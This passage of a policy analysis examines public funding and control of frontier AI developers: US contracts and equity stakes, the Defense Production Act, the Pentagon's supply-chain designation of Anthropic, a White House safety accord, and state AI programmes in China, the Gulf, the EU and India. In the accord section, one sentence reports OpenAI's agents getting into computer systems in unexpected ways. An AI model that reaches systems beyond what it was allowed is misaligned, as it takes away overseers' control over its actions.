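Genesis therefore fails the working test, and would fail even if every dollar of the Senate's draft went to a frontier developer. OpenAI's compute commitment for 2026 is about $137 million a day, so the draft's $467.8 million would cover about three and a half days of it. Some support also goes from companies to the government. FedScoop reports that companies have promised Genesis $2.5 billion in compute, access to their models and other help.

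### Military contracts

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, now SpaceXAI. The developers were to build prototypes for military and administrative use, so part of the money paid for new work and could count as state funding. Counting it makes very little difference, because even if Anthropic had received its whole $200 million in 2025 and spent all of it on research, public money would have covered about 2% of the company's costs that year.

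Civilian agencies paid even less. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply federal agencies with their chatbots at $1 for a year. The developers hoped to win a large customer, and meanwhile their investors were subsidising the government.

A much bigger military budget could change this, but only if the contracts paid for systems that didn't exist yet. Buying finished models would help only indirectly, because a developer with a reliable customer can borrow more easily.

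### OpenAI and the word "backstop"

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company hoped banks, private equity firms and perhaps the government would help finance its chips and data centres. She said a government guarantee, or "backstop", would make loans cheaper and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of the cost.

The second effect can matter more than the first. Suppose a lender will normally put up 60% of the cost of a $38 billion data centre, leaving the developer to find $15.2 billion. If a guarantee persuades the lender to put up 80%, the developer needs only $7.6 billion for each data centre and can build two with the same $15.2 billion. The government has spent nothing so far, but it would face losses on both if the developer failed.

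Friar withdrew the remark within hours. She wrote that OpenAI wasn't seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that using the word "backstop" had muddied her point. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because the country had at least five major developers and others would replace any that failed. Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. He said it had discussed guarantees only for chip factories in the United States.

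Sacks's argument is good if a single company fails through its own mistakes. It is much weaker if all five get into trouble together, which is more likely than it sounds because they share suppliers and investors. The government might then worry more about damage to banks and pensions than about losing a developer, as Tooze's comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests.

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, servers and electrical equipment. If the whole cost of a $38 billion data centre qualified, the credit would be worth $13.3 billion. Running the site for five years costs another $4.5 billion, so taxpayers would cover about 31% of the five-year total. At that rate, they would pay almost $8 billion a year towards $25 billion of research compute, or 17 times the Senate's draft budget for Genesis. This would be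 ordinary state funding, though it would cover less than half the cost. The credit would also be permanent and open to every developer, which makes it a more plausible route to large public spending on AI than a rescue of one company.

### What the government gives for its shares

While officials were ruling out a bailout, the government was already buying stakes in other companies. By the second half of 2026, it had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, worth around $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Earlier administrations usually made such investments during wars or crises and with the approval of Congress. Congress did not approve these deals, says Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

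The largest is the stake of roughly 10% in Intel. President Trump announced it in August 2025, days after he called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The government put in $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised Intel as grants under the 2022 CHIPS Act. In effect, it asked for shares in return for a subsidy that Intel had expected to get for nothing. Mint reports that the stake was worth as much as $61 billion before the share price fell, and about $41 billion afterwards.

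CBS News lists the terms of several deals, and they differ a great deal in whether the company gets any money.

| Deal | What the government gives | What it gets | New money for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | $8.9 billion | About 10% of the shares | Yes, though largely in place of grants |
| MP Materials (rare earth magnets) | $400 million | Preferred shares and a right to buy ordinary ones | Yes |
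| Lithium Americas | More time to repay a loan | Rights to buy 5% of the shares | No, but it keeps cash for longer |
| US Steel | Approval of its sale to a Japanese company | A "golden share" with a veto over some decisions | None from the government |
| OpenAI's reported offer | Nothing | 5% of the shares | No |

None of the completed deals in the table pays for frontier AI development. The Intel deal comes closest because Intel makes chips, though Nvidia and TSMC supply most of the chips used for AI.

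Trump has also considered a government stake in Nvidia. He told the New York Post in November 2026 that it was "probably not too late" to buy one, according to Mint. He had also said he was worried about legal problems, such as accusations of insider trading. The White House had just helped Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, get his job back, and Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares, CBS News reports. A spokesman says outside institutions manage Trump's investments. If the government bought existing shares on the stock market, the money would go to the sellers, and AI developers would benefit only if the government then used its influence to get them chips.

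### Stakes in the AI developers

Talks about government stakes in AI developers became public in June 2026. Chen (2026), in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*, reported that the administration was discussing a stake in OpenAI but hadn't settled the details. Other reports from the same weeks described early conversations with Anthropic about shares or a share of profits. In July the press reported Altman's idea that each leading developer should give 5% to a public fund. No deal had followed by early December.

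Such a deal would count as state funding only if the government paid for its shares. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking in late 2026, 5% of the company is worth about $62.5 billion. If OpenAI issues new shares and gives them to the government, the government gains $62.5 billion on paper and existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company, but OpenAI gets no money for its next training run. If the government buys the same shares at full price, OpenAI receives $62.5 billion, enough for two and a half years of research compute at its 2026 rate. For a while, that money could pay for more than half of OpenAI's development.

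Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, has proposed that the government own 50% of the large AI companies. Half of OpenAI alone would be worth about $625 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, more than a third of a year's federal discretionary budget. If the companies had to hand over the shares without payment, the proposal would be the largest change of ownership under discussion, but it would not fund any research.

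Government ownership of half a company could still affect who pays later. If the company put its profits into research, it would be spending money that could have been paid partly to the government as dividends. Under the working test, this counts as the company's own money because it came from customers, but the government would bear half the cost as a shareholder. And if private investors responded to losing half their holdings by refusing to buy new shares, the company might have to ask the government for the next $100 billion.

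### Thierer against state control, Ackerman for seizure

Adam Thierer argues against all these schemes in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that outright state ownership and the "soft" kind, in which he includes minority stakes and profit-sharing, both rest on the mistaken premise that AI is too important to leave to competition. He sees markets as a way of finding out which ideas work. Once the government is a co-owner, officials have to choose which companies to support and which technical approaches to develop, and he thinks they will choose badly. He would address worries about AI through broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone.

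His point about technical approaches is strongest when nobody knows which one is right, as in the DARPA and Japanese programmes of the 1980s. If the remaining work is mostly engineering, a government has fewer technical choices to get wrong. The argument also applies much more to an investor with power over research than to one with a 5% stake and no vote. But even a shareholder with no vote has a reason to protect its investment, a conflict of interest that DeHaven compares to that of a referee with a financial interest in one of the teams.

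Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, wants the state to confiscate AI companies. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy men. He points to researchers at the companies who put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10% but keep working. He also expects AI to destroy office jobs and thinks its owners have inflated a bubble that threatens the economy. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, meaning whether the public or the companies' owners decide. After readers interpreted an earlier version of his argument as a call for a bailout, he clarified that the owners should get nothing. He contrasts this with the French nationalisations of the 1980s, in which the state paid large sums to industry.

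If the developers are building something that dangerous, Ackerman is right that buying 5% of them is a feeble response. But government ownership might not make the technology safer, since a government in a race might take the same risks. If the government confiscated Anthropic under his plan, it would also have to honour the company's roughly $900 billion of purchase commitments and leases, renegotiate them or default on suppliers such as Google and Amazon. Few private investors would lend to the company afterwards. So although confiscation itself isn't state funding, the state would probably pay for any development that continued.

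Ackerman thinks the Defense Production Act could be the lever for taking the companies. As it stands, the Act doesn't go that far.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA in 1950, early in the Korean War, and most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them. One relevant part covers the government's power to give orders, and another covers its power to provide money.

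The ordering power lets officials require a company to accept a defence contract and fulfil it before its other work. Officials rate these orders DX or DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, but to control the general distribution of something in the civilian market, he must first find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without serious disruption. Companies that wilfully refuse to comply face criminal penalties, and those that comply have legal protection if doing so makes them break other contracts.

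The government pays for what it orders under the Defense Production Act, and the rules only stop a company from charging the government more than it charges comparable customers. In April 2020, for example, the government used the Act to order 30,000 ventilators from General Motors for about $490 million. Paying the full cost of a new AI system in the same way would be state funding, but ordering access to a finished model would not.

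Nobody has tested how far the power extends to AI. Giving the government priority access to a cloud company's chips would be close to the Act's original purpose. Ordering a developer to retrain a model to do things the developer has forbidden would be much further from it, because the government would be demanding a product that the company doesn't make.

The Act's financing power lets the government make loans, guarantee private ones, commit to buying future output and pay to expand production that defence depends on. The government could use it to fund chip factories or power equipment, and perhaps AI itself, since it also covers the use of new technologies for defence. A purchase commitment could also reassure TSMC about future demand. The president could issue a rated order immediately, but Congress has to provide the money for financing, and a sum on the scale of frontier AI, such as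 $100 billion for one project, would need a special vote.

### The steel mills in 1952

The original Act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. A president who wanted to seize an AI company today would need another source of authority, and in the leading case on that question, the court ruled against the president.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Steelworkers were about to strike, and Truman feared that ammunition would run short. The managers stayed and ran the mills for the government. The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Black wrote for the majority that the president's power had to come from a law or from the Constitution, and that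 neither authorised the seizure. Five years earlier, Congress had considered letting presidents seize industries in labour disputes and had decided against it.

Judges now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Jackson, who sorted presidential action by what Congress had said. The president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised him to act. If Congress has been silent, his power is uncertain and depends on circumstances. It is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress.

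A president who seized an AI developer without new legislation would probably be in the weakest legal position or the uncertain one. Congress once gave presidents a power to requisition property but let it lapse, and the Supreme Court's refusal to let Truman take the steel mills during a war would make it harder to defend taking a data centre in peacetime. A president might do better to argue that the DPA's power to allocate facilities already covers what he wants, which would put him in the strongest position if judges agreed. Congress could also pass a law authorising the seizure, but the Fifth Amendment would still require just compensation for private property, so Ackerman's plan to pay nothing would need more than a new statute.

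### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set a deadline and threatened that if Anthropic didn't give way, he would either use the Defense Production Act to compel it or declare it a supply chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Claude was essential to national security and the other that it was a danger.

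Hegseth chose the second. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that he announced the decision at the end of February and signed the formal determination on 3 March. The determination barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's contracts, including work by its suppliers. The government normally reserves this label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon still kept using Claude to support American operations in the war with Iran.

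Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, found that he had misused one of them and had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao voted to uphold it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

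Much of the case depended on how to read the 2018 law, which covers the risk that a supplier may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that manipulation in this list has to be malicious, and nobody had found any malice. The majority disagreed and found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory update it, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) and a second law firm's account both explain. The judges also gave weight to evidence that Claude had refused to answer questions at one agency, and to the Pentagon's fear that a refusal during a military operation could lead to deaths. They read ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

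The second account, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), points out that, by the same reasoning, a cloud company could be said to have power over its product if it says it will cut off a customer who doesn't pay. The government could also use this argument against any AI developer, since they all train their models and can update them.

The ruling also shows why *Youngstown* may protect developers less than it seems to. Truman lost that case because no statute authorized what he did. The judges in Washington ruled for Hegseth because he had a statute to rely on, which they read broadly. A president with a vaguely worded statute may be able to do a great deal to a developer without seizing it.

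On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, supported the request. They argued that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before carrying out the legally required review, and that developers would stop setting limits on their models if any limit could get them blacklisted. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by late November. Full courts rarely agree to rehear cases, but this one has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018, and Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks it will probably do so again.

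By then the Pentagon's position had hardened. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which cover much more than the two uses the company says it refused.

He was speaking the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. Investors had paid $83 a share in the sale, and the price closed at $97.17 on the first day. It fell the next morning but stayed above $83. Buyers knew about the designation but presumably weren't deterred because the Pentagon's contract had been worth $200 million at most, and Anthropic was taking in about that much every day. A developer with this much private money can afford to lose the government as a customer. The designation could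 do more damage than the lost contract if large companies dropped Claude to protect their own defence contracts.

The dispute gives the government one new reason to pay for development. If private developers attach conditions to their models, the Pentagon could fund its own model to avoid them. It doesn't need to yet, because it can buy from other developers. Within hours of Hegseth's decision, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified use. The government would have a stronger reason to fund a model if one developer had a large lead and refused to sell on the Pentagon's terms.

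### The White House accord

The administration has been much gentler with the developers as a group. On 29 September 2026, four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president, and Elon Musk for SpaceXAI. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

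Under the accord, each company promises to set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to check them and have a board committee read the results. The steps are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding" and the text leaves open the possibility of making them law later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies bear the cost, and the government gets neither shares nor a veto over releases.

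Officials and the companies met on 3 December to agree on dates. Each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor in place by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its controls and will aim to hold its first board committee meeting, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are supposed to ensure, among other things, that models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

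### The Super Intelligence Force

A few days after signing the accord, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which he prefers to call "super intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Its members include Michael from the Pentagon and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026).

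Trump told the Force to coordinate agencies and consult with companies, consumers and religious groups, but he announced no laboratory or research budget for it. It still looks a little like the beginning of the project that Aschenbrenner forecast, because an intelligence chief leads it and the Pentagon's technology chief takes part. It could end up running a national project if Congress ever paid for one.

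The Justice Department followed in November with its own task force. It will coordinate investigations and court cases involving AI, and protect American technology from foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. It will also advise on legislation that promotes innovation "without burdensome regulation". Better protection against theft would address part of Aschenbrenner's security argument without changing who pays for development.

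### After the midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January 2027. The clearest effect so far is on the government's shareholdings, as DeHaven told CBS News that the new majority is "definitely going to be looking into the equity stakes". Some Democrats had already asked for documents about several of the mining deals, and they want to know whether ownership influences permits and what happens to public money if an investment fails. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) also predicts investigations into the technology companies' dealings with the administration. Defense Daily reports that Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to handle those requests jointly with it, so the inquiries may be slow.

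A government stake in OpenAI or Anthropic would attract the same scrutiny, which makes a quick deal less attractive to both the government and the company. Democrats wouldn't necessarily object to a stake. Sanders, who caucuses with them in the Senate, wants one ten times the size of Altman's offer, though on terms set by law.

The change in Congress matters less for development spending than it might appear. Even with Republican majorities, the outgoing Congress refused Trump's request for $1.2 billion for AI and quantum research. A project at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about 100 times that amount every year, and from January Trump would also need Democratic votes to fund it.

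## State money for AI in China, the Gulf, Europe and India

The commission that asked Congress for a Manhattan Project wanted the United States to reach AGI before China. The Chinese state has put a great deal of money into AI, but most of what outsiders can trace has gone into chips, data centres and young companies. Private investors have paid for most of the work at the leading Chinese developers.

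### China's state investment funds

Much of the public money moves through government guidance funds, which invest state capital in industries that officials want to promote. These funds had raised commitments of 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) by the end of 2024, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*.

That figure is a poor measure of AI spending because it includes money promised but not paid in, and it covers 2,178 funds, some of which finance ordinary infrastructure. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of the funds' capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. A quarter of 7.7 trillion yuan is about $275 billion, or $14 billion a year over two decades. The true average is probably lower because some of the promised money never arrived, though spending in recent years may be well above that average.

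The national funds are easier to compare.

| Fund | Size | Year | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Fund", first phase | 138.7 billion yuan | 2014 | Chipmakers and their suppliers |
| "Big Fund", second phase | 204 billion yuan | 2019 | The same |
| "Big Fund", third phase | 344 billion yuan | 2024 | AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 60 billion yuan | 2025 | Young companies across the AI industry |
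| National venture capital guidance fund | 100 billion yuan | 2025 | Chips, quantum technology, medicines and AI |

The three phases of the chip fund total more than four times the two newer funds combined. The state-backed investment bank CICC says Chinese investment has concentrated on chips and other underlying technology because the country can't freely buy advanced chips abroad (cited in The Star's *China wants chips, US needs power*, 2026).

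The 60-billion-yuan AI fund could in principle finance a frontier developer. An official said in October 2026 that the fund had invested in a number of good projects, but he didn't name them or give amounts, according to Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026).

*Tiongkok Perkuat Kendali Modal Negara atas DeepSeek dan Startup AI* (2026), an article in the Indonesian newspaper Jawa Pos, cites data from the research company PitchBook. State-linked investors took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, compared with fewer than ten a year before 2018. All Chinese AI deals together were worth $10–11 billion a year from 2024, which gives a rough upper limit on what state-linked investors put into such deals in 2025. That limit is less than half of what OpenAI probably spent on research compute in 2026. It excludes data centres, bank loans and government research budgets.

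The way these funds work also makes them a poor source of money for AGI. National managers usually pass the capital to regional funds, which pass it to smaller funds that private investors often run. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they leave. Wang reports that more than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back an investor's shares if it misses a target, such as a date for listing on the stock market. A fund with a nominal life of 20 years can therefore demand its money back after three to five years.

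### Computing power and the telecoms companies

Local governments have also encouraged data centres. Developers proposed more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, but many of the finished sites have stood idle or run at only 20–30% of capacity. At that level, each hour of computing used costs the owner three to five times as much as it would in a full data centre.

Under its latest five-year plan, the government is trying to use this capacity better. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains in DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* that a national computing network will send work to underused sites, and that the government is trying to stop local officials from wasting money on new ones. This should make computing cheaper for many users, but it would help less with the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips working closely together.

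China's three big telecoms operators also build computing capacity. The state owns them, but China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* counts them as corporate investors alongside Alibaba and Tencent. Their spending is state funding only to the extent that it lets developers rent computing for less than the market price.

### Who pays for DeepSeek and Alibaba

DeepSeek had no outside investors until 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made his fortune with a hedge fund. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the company raised about 50 billion yuan in its first funding round, which closed in June, and that Liang put in around 20 billion himself. The press had expected the Big Fund to lead the round, and the Jawa Pos article from May even says that the fund had already invested. Jiang's later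 account, which draws on people who knew the deal, is more reliable on who led, but it leaves open whether the Big Fund took a smaller part.

State companies clearly joined DeepSeek's second funding round, in November. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) identifies the investors from company registration records. DeepSeek hasn't published the amount raised, but earlier reports put it at about 105.5 billion yuan. The records support this, because the new investors' 17.3% stake in a company valued at 615.5 billion yuan is worth 106.5 billion.

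Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL were the largest contributors, with about 9.6% each. China Mobile and a company under CITIC Securities, both state-backed, contributed about 7.7% each. China Telecom, also state-linked, contributed less than the 7.2% that came from the fifth-largest investor. The three state-linked investors therefore supplied between 15% and 23% of the round, or $2.4–3.6 billion.

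The real share could be higher, because private venture funds in China hold a lot of state money. Wang says state-owned capital made up 82% of new contributions to such funds in 2024. If venture funds supplied a quarter of DeepSeek's round and 82% of their money came from the state, the public share would rise to 36–43%. That is still less than half, and it concerns one round at a company that had already built several leading models with private money.

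Alibaba pays for its own AI work and can raise money from the stock market. Its capital expenditure was 67.68 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*. That is more than the national AI fund has to spend over its whole life, though not all of Alibaba's spending went on AI.

However, Chinese developers might need public money sooner than American ones. Alibaba's profit fell by 75% in the same quarter, and it later sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to pay for more AI development. The Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT (2026) says the Chinese AI industry's profits are weak, partly because developers give away their models and hope to earn money later. But investors offered DeepSeek so much that it doubled its original fundraising target of 50 billion yuan.

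### Does China have a central AGI project?

There is some evidence that China is moving towards central control. State companies now own part of DeepSeek, and Liang has repeatedly told investors that he wants to build AGI. The Jawa Pos article reports that since April 2026 strategic AI companies have needed official approval to accept American investment. A national computing network would also make it easier for the government to take over capacity in an emergency.

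But each of these also fits ordinary industrial policy. Liang led the first funding round to keep control of DeepSeek, and the second brought in so many investors that none is likely to direct the company. The state's own money is spread across thousands of funds, many of which back robots, self-driving cars and other uses of AI. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained that so many similar efforts wasted computing power. A government running a single crash programme would probably have merged some of these efforts.

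Chinese commentators also write as if the large public effort has yet to happen. In July 2026, Caixin Global's *America Risks an AI Bubble While China Risks Falling Behind* argued that China was investing too little and should use state finance and bank loans to build advanced computing centres, even if some of the money was wasted.

Wang compares the policy to China's support for electric cars. About 500 electric car companies started between 2015 and 2019, roughly 400 of them later closed, and the survivors became very competitive abroad. This approach is almost the opposite of the Manhattan Project, which had one goal and one customer. A secret AGI project could still exist alongside the public programme. But it would need many advanced chips, which Chinese companies are already short of, so a big diversion would be hard to hide from the companies that lost out.

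### Gulf money in American AI

Public money from the Gulf is much more closely tied to the leading developers. Kalash describes the Gulf states as building AI through their sovereign wealth funds. Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024 to invest in AI, and in January 2025 MGX became one of the first investors in Stargate, OpenAI's programme of American data centres. MGX was also expected to invest in OpenAI's funding round in late 2026.

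At present valuations, a fund that buys new shares in a developer gets a very small stake for its money. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking, $10 billion buys 0.8% of the company. If Gulf funds supplied half of the roughly $130 billion that OpenAI still needs by 2030, they would own about 5% of the company at that valuation. If all their money went on research, they would have paid for about 15% of the research compute. They would have few votes, and OpenAI would have no reason to let them choose what to train.

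American law also limits Gulf governments' influence. A US government committee reviews foreign investments in companies with sensitive technology, and it can block a deal or bar the investor from seeing technical information. So a Gulf government could help pay for a frontier model without learning more about it than any other shareholder.

Investment in data centres is different because the state can earn its money back in rent. In 2025 the Abu Dhabi company G42 agreed to build a one-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. By Epoch AI's estimate of typical prices, a site that size costs about $38 billion. If OpenAI pays a normal rent, its own customers and investors are paying for the computing, rather than Abu Dhabi.

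A data-centre landlord can have some influence over its tenants when computing capacity is scarce, because it can favour one of them or refuse to renew a lease. A host government could also threaten to cut off the electricity or seize the machines. But it needs American permission to import advanced chips, and would be unlikely to get more of them after such a threat.

### Europe's gigafactories

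The European Union wants to support up to seven "AI gigafactories", large data centres for training and running models. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports that the EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion, and the European Commission expects at least €20 billion more from private investors.

From its half of the public money, the EU can give up to four smaller projects €100 million each in a first phase and €400 million each in a second. Up to three larger projects can each receive twice as much. That makes €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second. Only the first billion is available now. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028–2034, which governments haven't agreed on, according to Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*.

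Public money for AI gigafactories will buy computing time at sites that private consortia build and operate (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The Commission says this will cover 34% of the cost, but industry experts quoted in a report relayed by Fakti.bg say the 34% applies only to the AI chips. If they are right and chips make up 60% of a site's cost, as servers do in Epoch AI's example, the public share of the total is about 20%.

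Each of the smaller gigafactories must eventually have at least 75,000 advanced processors, according to Agence Europe. If each processor had the computing power of two or three H100s, one site would have about a tenth of the compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That is enough to train a large model, but companies, universities and public bodies would share the sites, and the rules reserve half the capacity for running models. Industry experts also doubt that many European companies want to rent compute to train their own models.

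Construction hasn't begun. The Commission expected four or five proposals when it first asked for expressions of interest, but it received 77, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). Firm bids have been harder to get. The original deadline of 12 November 2026 has moved to 4 February 2027 for the smaller sites, so that governments can find their share of the money, and to 3 December 2026 for the larger ones, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) says nobody had submitted a bid before the first extension. That isn't surprising three weeks before a deadline. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, attributes the delay to the time governments need to arrange finance and contracts.

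### India's AI mission

India's programme is much smaller but pays directly for new models. The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of 10,372 crore rupees, a little over $1 billion, for five years. Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* reports that about 44% is for computing capacity and 19% for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks.

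India's government has chosen 20 proposals for indigenous AI models, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). If they shared the model budget equally, each would get roughly $11 million. By August 2026, officials had also approved a total of 9.3 million hours of subsidised chip time for 237 projects. That is about 8% of the 112 million chip-hours needed for a single training run of 10^26 operations in Denain and Wu's example.

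One of the first results is EKA-1, a model with 26 billion parameters that Socket AI trained on 7.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training it took about 1.2 × 10^24 operations, based on a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. That is about 6% of the compute used to train GPT-4, a model from 2023. EKA-1 supports more than 100 languages and can run without an internet connection, which may be more useful to an Indian ministry than slightly better performance in mathematics.

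India has budgeted far more for chips than for AI. In July 2026 the cabinet approved 1.27 trillion rupees for a semiconductor programme, about 12 times the budget of the AI mission, according to Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore* (2026).

American companies spend on a different scale. The four largest planned to invest an average of about $183 billion each in 2026.

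| Programme | Public money | Time for an average one of the four companies to invest as much |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission, five years | About $1.2 billion | 2 days |
| EU gigafactories, money available now | About $1.1 billion | 2 days |
| EU gigafactories, full EU and national share | About $11.4 billion | 23 days |
| China's national AI fund | About $8.2 billion | 16 days |
| China's Big Fund, third phase | About $47.5 billion | 3 months |

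### Would one state project force others to follow?

Governments react to foreign progress in AI. Wang links the second phase of China's Big Fund to the shock of AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players, and the third phase to ChatGPT. China set up its national AI fund within days of new American export controls in January 2025. The EU presents its gigafactories as a way to catch up with the United States and China, according to the Associated Press's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

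However, AlphaGo and ChatGPT came from private companies, so it doesn't take a state project to provoke a response. The responses have been modest. American companies now invest more each year than an Apollo-sized project would cost, and no foreign government has tried to match them. If the US government took over the same work, its rivals wouldn't immediately face a competitor with more chips or better researchers.

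Today a European or Indian company can pay to use a leading American model. An American national project could keep its best models secret or give them only to the armed forces, which would give other governments a much stronger reason to build their own. But the United States would probably also keep more of the chips for itself, which would make building those models harder.

Levin and Maas's prisoner's dilemma assumes two governments that can both sprint. The table uses rounded GDP figures to show what matching Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year would cost each government.

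| Government | Share of GDP | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.8% | Designs most of them, but depends on factories in Taiwan |
| European Union | About 1.1% | Can buy American chips while Washington allows it |
| China | About 1.2% | American controls limit imports, and domestic supply is short |
| India | About 6% | Buys imported chips |
| United Arab Emirates | About 40% | Needs American permission |

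A Chinese government that feared for its survival could pay the yearly cost of about 1.6 trillion yuan, more than twice the size of all three phases of the Big Fund combined, but it would struggle to buy the hardware. If export controls doubled what China paid for the same computing, it would have to spend 2.4% of GDP to match the American project, and it might not find enough chips at any price. A Chinese sprint today would probably have to begin with chip factories, which take years to build and already receive much of the state's money.

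The EU as a whole is rich enough too, but $244 billion is more than its annual budget, so national governments would have to provide most of the money. They have needed extra months to arrange their share of a €10 billion programme. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories, so the hardware remains American, as Stan (2026) notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*.

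India couldn't spend 6% of its GDP on such a project without deep cuts to other spending. The Emirates couldn't pay for one out of yearly income, but Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds hold well over $1 trillion and could cover the three-year cost of $732 billion by selling much of what they own. The Emirates would still need American chips and would have to attract most of the researchers from abroad.

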